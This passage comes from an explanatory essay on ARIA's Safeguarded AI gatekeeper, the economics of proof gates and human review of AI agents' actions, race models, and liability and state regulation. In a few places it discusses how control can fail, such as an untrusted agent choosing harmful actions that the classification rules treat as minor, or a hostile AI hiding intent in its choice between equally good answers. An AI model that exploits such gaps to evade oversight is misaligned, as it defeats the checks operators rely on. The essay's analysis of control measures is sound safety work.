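A controller that never acts is useless, but it satisfies this requirement perfectly because it can't harm anyone who would otherwise have been safe. The developers therefore also need to specify what counts as success at the task.

It may be impossible to prove in advance that a large neural network will always behave safely. Dalrymple therefore allowed for a gate that checks each action as the system runs, with a simpler controller as a backup. Before each action, the gate must certify that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it can't do so in time, the backup takes over immediately.

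Suppose a battery must always keep 20 megawatt-hours (MWh) in reserve for power cuts. It holds 55 MWh, and the AI proposes selling power at 60 megawatts for half an hour, which would use 30 MWh and leave 25. The backup needs up to five minutes to stop a sale, which could use another 5 MWh. That would still leave the required 20 MWh, so the gate allows the sale.

A 66-megawatt sale would leave 22 MWh in the battery, and the five minutes could use another 5.5 MWh. The gate rejects the sale, and the backup leaves the battery idle. If the backup could actually stop the sale within a minute, the rejection is false. The grid stays safe, but the operator loses about £2,600 of revenue at £80 per MWh.

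A backup like this greatly reduces the harm from false rejections, provided the system has a safe state to return to, such as a battery sitting idle. A patient who needs both warfarin and an antibiotic can't safely go without either drug, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

Proofs also have to be very strict when a system acts often. If each step has at most a probability δ of reaching a state from which the backup can't recover, the risk over N steps is at most Nδ. A system that acts every half-hour takes 17,520 steps a year, so keeping the annual risk below one in 10,000 by this method requires δ to be below about six in a billion. Engineers who can't justify such a low figure will need wider safety margins, which will make the gate reject more good sales.

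### What would have counted as success

Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety doesn't matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". He planned to refute two common objections about competitiveness. The first was that training an AI system to meet a provable specification would cost too much to be competitive. In the machine-learning phase, he planned to answer this with a controller that, in simulation, performed better than uncertified controllers and coped better with unexpected events. The second objection was that nobody would use such a system, which he planned to answer in the applications phase by getting an organisation to run one in practice.

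These tests were demanding. The first would have revealed excessive false rejections, because a controller that kept handing over to its backup would have lost to uncertified rivals.

The choice of applications favoured the gate, however. Dalrymple wanted reasonably predictable problems that scientists already understood in principle and where unreliability was keeping AI out. Grid balancing fits this description, so success there would have provided little evidence about actions that are hard to justify formally, such as those based on a nurse's impression that a patient doesn't look right.

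In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, recorded before the programme changed course, Dalrymple said the approach would not produce AI workers that could step into any office job, and that only a minority of valuable work would be worth specifying in enough detail. He thought the largest drawback would be a different business model, since a company would have to build tools and institutions for each use instead of selling one general product over the internet.

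Dalrymple did not expect companies to give up chatbots. Developers had said they would stop if their models reached certain dangerous abilities, and he offered the gatekeeper as a way to keep earning money from those models. The gated system would then only have to be better than no system, which is much easier than competing with an ungated one.

### A wager on international agreement

Dalrymple hoped that a working example would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only through such gates. He tested the logic with a simple game between two developers. The payoffs below are for the first developer, on a scale from 0 (a catastrophic accident) to 1 (winning the race with ungated AI that turns out well).

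| | Second developer uses gates | Second developer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer uses gates** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **First developer doesn't** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each developer does better by using gates if the other uses them, and by racing if the other doesn't. Both using gates and both racing can therefore last, and each developer needs to be confident that the other will use gates before it will choose them.

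The figures assume that ungated AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, compared with 0.6% for gated AI. They also assume that gates would be needed for ten years, during which gated AI would deliver about 17% of the economic value of ungated AI.

The 17% matters little, because by this calculation the agreement would survive even if the gates rejected everything and delivered no value for those ten years. Using them would still yield 0.59, against 0.50, when the other developer also used them. The model discounts the future at about 5% a year, so nearly 60% of all future value comes after the ten years are over.

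The accident risk matters far more. With the other figures unchanged, the agreement breaks down if the accident risk from ungated AI is below about 34%, because each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does.

The model is about states or developers that can wait a decade, but a grid operator choosing software can't wait that long. False rejections could therefore still make the product fail commercially, even if they hardly affected the treaty.

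### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase, for which it had set aside £18 million for a single organisation to develop the AI systems that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

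ARIA also shrank the applications phase. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) had announced nine research teams across the UK in this area. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, those teams would finish their projects, but the agency cancelled the planned second round for physical systems such as power grids and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity.

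ARIA explained that the original plan had assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that rapid progress had disproved this. The change affects competitiveness because Dalrymple had offered the gatekeeper as a way to use models that would otherwise be withheld. Once companies released such models to the public, customers could benefit from them without a gatekeeper.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the programme's new direction in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would instead help society withstand attacks and accidents, starting with more secure software.

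Dalrymple was blunter in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July interview on The Cognitive Revolution. He still considered the original plan technically feasible, but no longer politically feasible. He pointed to China's reported effort to build its own advanced chipmaking equipment, which gave its leaders a reason to keep racing. He also said that governments and companies had come to see the risk as lower since about 2024. In his own model, a falling estimate of the accident risk would make the agreement collapse.

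### What the change says about false rejections

ARIA attributed these decisions to the pace of AI progress, the open release of powerful models and the declining prospects for agreement. It did not cite false rejections as a reason for any of them, so the change does not prove that gates reject too many good actions.

ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase before choosing anyone to build the controller, so nobody made the planned comparison with uncertified rivals. The programme therefore produced no false rejection rate and no evidence either way on whether a certified controller can compete.

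In one of the programme's applications projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. ARIA reports that the team is working with industrial partners to build and test products. ARIA's account gives no results from a working gatekeeper, so it doesn't show whether one would help more drugs arrive on time or how many good shipments it would block.

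The cybersecurity work is larger. ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In a separate call, it invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles.

This work largely avoids the false rejections that an agent's owner would notice. An AI system can try repeatedly to prove that a firewall is secure before anyone installs it, and a failed attempt wastes computing time. Once installed, the firewall needs no new proof for each connection. A clinic or shop whose agent must formally justify each action separately gains much less from this work.

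Tegmark and Omohundro had recommended cybersecurity as an early target because its rules are easier to write. For example, people can specify fairly precisely that nobody should enter a computer without valid credentials. There is also good evidence that security proofs are useful in practice. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

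### Is verified software uncompetitive?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the software-testing specialist who also criticised the DNA proposal, supports formal verification as one safety method among several. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects to using it as a replacement for general AI. He calls this approach "uncompetitive" because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming ordinary software on some tasks, and expects people to use general AI for them.

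He also doubts that developers can keep AI confined to making tools. A user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeating the process in a loop. A gate on the robot could check those commands, but someone would have to make the user install it.

His objection is most damaging to Tegmark and Omohundro's original vision, in which ordinary code mostly replaces neural networks. With the gatekeeper, a neural network can still choose the actions, which are checked as the system runs, so the system can keep the abilities that make machine learning useful.

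Still, Dalrymple himself guessed in July that tasks suitable for a strict version of his scheme generate only 5% to 12% of economic output. That version accepts an AI's answer only with a proof that the answer is the single best one, so that a hostile AI can't hide anything in its choice between equally good answers. For a task like designing a face mask, Dalrymple imagined the strict version using around fifty tie-breaking criteria, and it would deliberately reject every good design except one. The estimate is rough, and a version that accepted any safe answer could cover more, but even Dalrymple doesn't expect the strict version to replace general AI.

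The best reply to Hatfield-Dodds is that gated AI doesn't always have to compete with ungated AI. Ammann argues that weak verification harms society by allowing security failures and by leaving people without the trust they need to adopt beneficial uses of AI. If a regulator won't let an unproven AI run the grid, a gated one only has to outperform the existing controller.

Suppose AI could cut the cost of balancing the grid by 10%, but the gate returns control to the existing system a fifth of the time. If the savings are spread evenly over time, the operator still saves 8%, so even a 20% false rejection rate would be tolerable. The gain would be smaller if the gate intervened mostly on stormy evenings, when good decisions save the most money.

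This reply depends on operators continuing to distrust ungated AI, and they may come to trust it after enough testing. Many programmers already let Claude Code work without approval prompts, though a mistake on the power grid would harm far more people who never agreed to the risk. ARIA also hasn't measured how many useful systems its approach blocks.

Proponents also reply that AI makes guarantees cheaper. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers could reuse a good specification and proof method for each new AI system, whereas they would have to repeat expensive safety tests every time. The cheap proofs of contest programs support the part of this claim about proof search.

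Hatfield-Dodds replies that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions and that a world model at least makes them visible. They also give a formula that shows how much is at stake. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof over n steps assures safety with a probability of at least

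(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the proof allows a one in 10,000 chance of error per half-hour, it guarantees only about a 17% chance of a year without error. The grid might be much safer than that, but the proof wouldn't establish it. Allowing for more possibilities in the model would strengthen the guarantee but cause more false rejections.

AI can help build and check these models, but the proponents don't expect it to remove the human work. Ammann notes that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people must review. Dalrymple imagines many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, doing this work for a broad scientific model of the Earth. A grid model is far smaller, but it needs constant maintenance because every new set of rooftop solar panels changes how much power a neighbourhood draws.

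## When gating only high-stakes actions can compete

A grid operator choosing between gated and ungated software will compare what each one earns. If every action needs a proof, the gated product usually earns less. Selective gating, which requires proofs only for high-stakes actions and has a person review rejections, is more promising.

### What one gated action gains or loses

Take a high-stakes action that would simply run if there were no gate. The gate changes the operator's expected result in four ways:

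1. It prevents some harm. The action is harmful with probability p, the gate rejects a share g of harmful actions, and reviewers wrongly allow a share m of those. A harmful action causes a loss L, of which the operator bears a share σ and other people bear the rest. The gate therefore saves the operator p·g·(1−m)·σL.
2. It holds up good actions. The gate rejects a share r of them, which is the false rejection rate. Each review costs c in wages and delay. Review restores a share h of the rejected good actions, and the rest lose their value v. The cost is (1−p)·r·[(1−h)v + c].
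3. Reviewers also spend time on the harmful actions that the gate rejects, which costs p·g·c.
4. Every gated action costs k for its proof, including a share of the work on the specification and the world model.

Harmful actions that the gate accepts do the same damage with or without it, so they drop out. The operator's gain per gated action is

p·g·(1−m)·σL − (1−p)·r·[(1−h)v + c] − p·g·c − k.

Setting this to zero gives the highest false rejection rate at which the gate still pays:

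r* = {p·g·[(1−m)σL − c] − k} / {(1−p)·[(1−h)v + c]}.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose one gated action in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001) and the gate rejects 95% of those (g = 0.95), missing the rest because the specification omits some kinds of harm. A good action is worth $200 and a proof costs $2. Reviewing a rejected action costs $30, and review restores 90% of the good actions that the gate rejected. Each false rejection then costs 0.1 × $200 + $30 = $50 on average.

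| Loss from a harmful action | Operator's share | Harmful actions that reviewers wrongly allow | Gating pays if the false rejection rate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 30% | 50% | anything up to 100% |
| $1,000,000 | 30% | 86.4% | below about 74% |
| $1,000,000 | 5% | 86.4% | below about 9% |
| $1,000 | 30% | 50% | never low enough |

The 86.4% is the share of dangerous commands that testers approved in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment. If reviewers approve harmful actions at that rate, the gate saves 0.001 × 0.95 × 0.136 × $300,000 = $38.76 per action. Proofs and reviews of harmful actions cost $2.03, and the remaining $36.73 covers false rejections up to a rate of about 74%. In the last row, the gate saves 14 cents per action, which doesn't cover the proof.

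These limits are generous because the formula compares the gate with no check. An operator that already runs a classifier should count only the harm the classifier misses. If it misses 17%, as Anthropic's did in March, p falls to 0.00017, and the 74% in the second row falls to about 9%. This assumes the gate catches the same share of the remaining harmful actions.

### Should a person be able to overrule the gate?

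Human review reduces the cost of false rejections, but reviewers also approve some harmful actions that the gate had rejected. In the example with a $1,000,000 loss and a false rejection rate of 5%, review recovers about $7.50 per gated action by restoring good actions, but adds about $142 in expected losses if reviewers wrongly allow half of the harmful actions they see. In that case, the operator would do far better to make every rejection final.

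A single wrong approval costs the operator $300,000, while restoring a good action saves only $150 after the cost of the review, so one mistake cancels the savings from 2,000 restored good actions. About one in 54 rejected actions is harmful, so review is worthwhile here only if reviewers wrongly allow fewer than about 2.6% of the harmful actions.

If the loss is only $50,000, review pays as long as reviewers wrongly allow less than about 52%. It also pays if the rejected actions are valuable enough. For example, a patient who needs both warfarin and an antibiotic loses much more than $200 when a rejection stands. If v is $20,000 and the loss is again $1,000,000, review recovers almost $900 per gated action, which is more than the losses caused even by reviewers who wrongly allow 86.4%.

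So falling back on human review is most useful when the stakes are moderate or the need is urgent. An operator can't assume that human review makes a gate on the most dangerous actions more competitive, unless the operator's reviewers are much better than the testers were.

### Why verification pays only within a band of stakes

In the formula, the gain from gating keeps rising as the loss grows. But an operator can also decline to let the agent act at all, and when the loss is large enough, that becomes the best choice.

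In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for agents that rely on stored facts. Their agent can act on a stored fact, spend resources to check it first, or decline to act. The checks are ordinary ones, such as asking a customer to confirm an address, rather than formal proofs.

Suppose an agent has stored a supplier's account number that has a 2% chance of being out of date. Not paying costs $200. A phone call costs $5 and gives the right answer 99% of the time. If X is the loss from paying the wrong account, the expected costs are:

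- paying at once: 0.02X
- declining: $200
- calling first, and paying only if the supplier confirms the number: $10.92 + 0.0002X

The $10.92 is the cost of the call plus the expected loss from a 2.96% chance of losing $200 because the call indicates that the number is wrong, whether or not it is. The agent should pay at once if X is below about $550, call if X is between $550 and about $945,000, and decline without calling if X is higher, because even a confirmed number has about a 1 in 4,850 chance of being wrong. If the call is right only 90% of the time, the range for calling shrinks to between about $1,570 and $86,000. With a perfect check, the range has no upper limit, provided the check costs less than the value it can save.

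A proof gate can also let harm through, because its specification or world model can be wrong and reviewers can overrule it. In the second row of the table, where gating appears worthwhile at rates up to 74%, that remaining harm costs the operator an expected $261 per action. The action is worth only $200, so the agent shouldn't take it at all.

With a false rejection rate of 5% and the operator bearing 30% of the loss, the example gives these bands:

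| Harmful actions that reviewers wrongly allow | Gating beats no gate above a loss of | Gating beats declining below a loss of |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $16,000 | $13 million |
| 50% | $32,000 | $1.2 million |
| 86.4% | $117,000 | $750,000 |

Better review widens the band in both directions. If a person could do the job instead of the agent, declining would cost less than $200 and the upper limits would be lower.

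### Sixty-three reviewers

Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day. The company gates 2% of them, the gate rejects 30% of those, and each review takes five minutes. That makes

1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 6,000 reviews a day,

or 500 hours of work, which needs about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Gating every action at the same rejection rate would need 3,125, so selectivity makes an enormous difference. But 63 is a minimum. It leaves no time for breaks, and if many rejections arrive at once, some good actions will wait for hours.

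A 30% rejection rate is high but plausible. Wang and colleagues built a gate based on their theory and tested it in two simulated environments. In ToolSandbox, it let through every safe action that they could evaluate and none of the harmful ones. They transferred only the gate's core to AppWorld, where it let through 70.5% of safe actions and 15.8% of harmful ones. The share of AppWorld tasks that agents completed fell from 35.5% without a gate to 28.0% with it, while the share of runs that caused harm fell from 19.5% to 10.0%. An operator that hired enough staff to handle ToolSandbox's rejection rate would have far too few for AppWorld's.

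*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also points out that review capacity doesn't grow when agents become faster. If the company's agents take ten times as many actions next year, the company will need 625 reviewers or a much lower rejection rate. Hurrying the reviewers is a poor solution, because a reviewer who spends thirty seconds on each case will probably allow more harmful actions, which would narrow the band of stakes in which gating is worthwhile.

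The same work cites evidence that people check AI output more carefully when checking takes less effort or when the consequences of an error are more obvious to them. A proof gate could reduce the effort by showing the reviewer the exact statement that the agent failed to prove, such as "the transfer fee is at most €20". The reviewer could then look up one fact instead of reconstructing the whole transaction. But researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing AI suggestions also apply to reviewing AI actions.

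### Can anyone know the stakes beforehand?

Everything so far assumes that the operator can identify the 2% of actions that matter. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends focusing human attention on consequential changes that are hard to reverse, cases of high uncertainty, and actions that affect people other than the user. This advice is sensible, but an agent's software needs a test to determine which actions meet these criteria.

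The name of the tool isn't enough to identify a high-stakes action. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent has stored a customer's address and is about to ship a parcel there. If the parcel contains printed documents, a mistake hardly matters, but if it contains something valuable, the agent should confirm the address first. The tool, the address and the chance that the address is out of date are the same in both cases. When Wang and colleagues gave their gate the size of the possible loss, it ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases, and no harmful high-loss action went ahead. Without that information, 64.2% of high-loss cases ended in a harmful action.

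The researchers acknowledge that a person has to set that loss by hand where no program can calculate it, and that a wrong figure silently moves the boundary between acting and declining. Their simulations also don't score damage to reputation or harm that appears later.

A gate can also check an action too early. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that an agent's final action can differ materially from the request and plan behind it, since the amount and recipient may be filled in only at the end. They therefore propose that the gate check the action once every detail is set, and again if anything relevant changes. Their design covers only the classes of action that the operator has declared in advance.

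Some actions look harmless even in their final form. An agent that updates a supplier's bank details moves no money, so a rule based on payment size would class the update as routine. If the new details are wrong, next month's payment goes to the wrong account. If a quarter of harmful high-stakes actions are wrongly classed as routine, a gate that catches 95% of the harmful actions it checks catches only about 71% overall. Classing every doubtful action as high-stakes would avoid this, but if that raised the gated share from 2% to 10%, the company would need about 313 reviewers.

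An untrusted agent makes classification harder still, because it can look for a harmful action that the rules class as minor. The test that separates high-stakes actions from low-stakes ones therefore needs as much protection as the proof checker.

### Small harms that add up

Selective gating leaves 980,000 of the company's daily actions to lighter checks. If one in 10,000 of them does $100 of damage, the total is $9,800 a day, or about $3.6 million a year. A $2 proof for each action would not be worthwhile, since the expected damage per action is one cent. But over a year, the ungated actions would do as much damage as three or four of the million-dollar accidents the gate is meant to prevent.

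When the damage from many actions adds up in one place, the gate can also depend on the total. Suppose a refund needs a proof if it is $500 or more, or if it would take the day's total above $20,000. An agent can then issue 400 refunds of $50 without a proof, but the next $50 refund needs one. This also limits how much an agent can pay out by splitting a large payment into small ones. The drawback is that an ordinary customer's refund may be the one that crosses the limit.

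Other harms build up across many actions without anything keeping a running total. An agent might disclose someone's employer in one message, their street in another and their working hours in a third. None of these is serious alone, but together they could help a stalker. A chatbot that slightly overstates the case for risky investments might do little damage to each customer but a great deal across a million of them. The company could measure such effects by sampling conversations, but only after many had occurred. A proof for each message would not help either, because the harm comes from the messages' combined or average effect.

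### The price of insisting

A company that accepts all these costs may compete with one that doesn't. AI safety researchers call this kind of cost an alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He was talking about AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants, whereas a proof gate restrains an AI whatever it is trying to do, but the commercial problem is the same.

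LessWrong describes an *alignment tax* that ranges from zero, where making a system safe sacrifices nothing, to a maximum, where it destroys all the system's usefulness. A gate that rejected every action would impose the maximum. Christiano distinguishes reducing the tax from making companies or governments willing to accept it. In the formula, fewer false rejections and less resource-intensive proofs reduce the tax. Raising σ, the operator's share of the loss, makes the tax worth accepting.

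Gating only high-stakes actions can add little cost. In the example, at a false rejection rate of 5%, proofs, reviews and lost actions cost about $4.50 per gated action, or 9 cents when averaged over all the company's actions. At a false rejection rate of 30%, the average rises to 34 cents. Customers might accept that much for a better safety record, though a customer whose urgent action waited all day could lose far more than the average.

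### How a race erodes safety

Competition can make even a small tax hard to sustain. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. Capability varies at random between 0 and μ, so a team gains a lot by skimping on safety when μ is low. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

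Suppose n teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s·e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1.

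With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams, either halving the enmity or doubling μ reduces the chance to zero. A gate that slows a team less works like a higher μ, since a rival gains less of a lead by leaving it out.

If the two teams in the first case know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues find that disaster is always least likely in their model when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks.

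The model fits leading AI developers better than companies that run payment agents. It allows only one winner, but many companies can sell office software at once. A company with a slower but safer product may keep the customers who care most about safety, much as Rust coexists with C++. The model also leaves out customers and courts, which could punish a team that cuts corners.

### Making operators bear more of the loss

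Courts can change σ, the operator's share of the loss. In the example, cutting that share from 30% to 5% lowered the acceptable false rejection rate from 74% to 9%, even though the accident was equally bad for society. If the operator bore the whole loss, it would prefer the gate to no gate at any false rejection rate, even with the careless reviewers. For an agent that mostly endangers strangers, a change in liability could therefore increase adoption of the gate more than a better prover would.

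How much σ rises depends on the kind of liability. Under strict liability, the operator pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under fault-based liability, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so leaving out a gate is expensive only if a court would consider the omission careless. American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented, which is nearly the calculation above with σ set to 1. But to make that comparison, a court would need evidence about false rejections, which few operators have.

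Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours keeping the fault-based rules. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to exercise reasonable care, that obeying AI legislation should not protect them from liability, and that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that it is not enough because the incentives are misaligned. For example, a start-up with $2 million can't pay for $50 million of damage, so it would bear at most 4% of the loss, whatever the law requires.

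Compulsory insurance could close part of that gap, since the insurer would pay the victims. But an insured operator no longer bears most of the loss, so it has less reason to install a gate. The insurer could restore the incentive by charging gated operators less. In the example with careless reviewers, the gate prevents about $39 of expected loss to the operator per action, so an insurer could offer a sizeable discount and still save money. It would need good estimates of p and g to set the discount, and rare accidents provide little data.

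### Rules for every firm

A law like the one Tegmark and Omohundro proposed would prevent competitors from operating without a gate, but a badly written one would force the whole industry to reject some good actions.

Companies left to themselves may not buy too little verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose how much AI capacity to install and how much to spend on verification that keeps the AI on useful work. In this model, if the firms face no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. But shifting a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare even where adding verification alone would not. This suggests that a rule should tie the required verification to how much AI a firm uses.

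The American state laws of 2026 don't go nearly that far. In July, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law based on the same template for the largest AI developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the laws centre on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Illinois alone adds an annual independent audit, from 2028, for developers with revenue above $500 million. A developer can meet all these requirements without formally justifying any of its agents' actions, and the requirements don't apply to a shop or clinic that only uses an agent.

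The penalties wouldn't change the calculation much either. New York lowered its maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the new maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. Still, three states have now agreed on largely the same definitions and thresholds, which would make it easier to add a common requirement for high-stakes actions later.

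### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its models' security and alignment. Its competitors did not have to do the same. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

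Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's price is weak evidence that investors did not object to the announcement, and they may have been reacting to rumours from the same weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

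The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it appears. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continued, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up.

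During the delay, Anthropic's customers could keep working with its existing models without interruption. A proof gate would be more disruptive, because a false rejection interrupts a task already under way, and this can happen every day for as long as the gate is on. The delay therefore shows that a leading company can withstand a temporary disadvantage of its own choosing, but it is weak evidence of whether customers would tolerate a permanent gate.

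Amodei thinks one company's example can spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low for its spread to justify a faster race.

People inside the industry doubt that leading by example is enough. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international tools for slowing down together. ARIA once hoped for a similar consensus around its gatekeeper. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei accompanied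 the delay with a call for a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would apply to whole models, so a company could comply and still let its agents make large payments without a proof.
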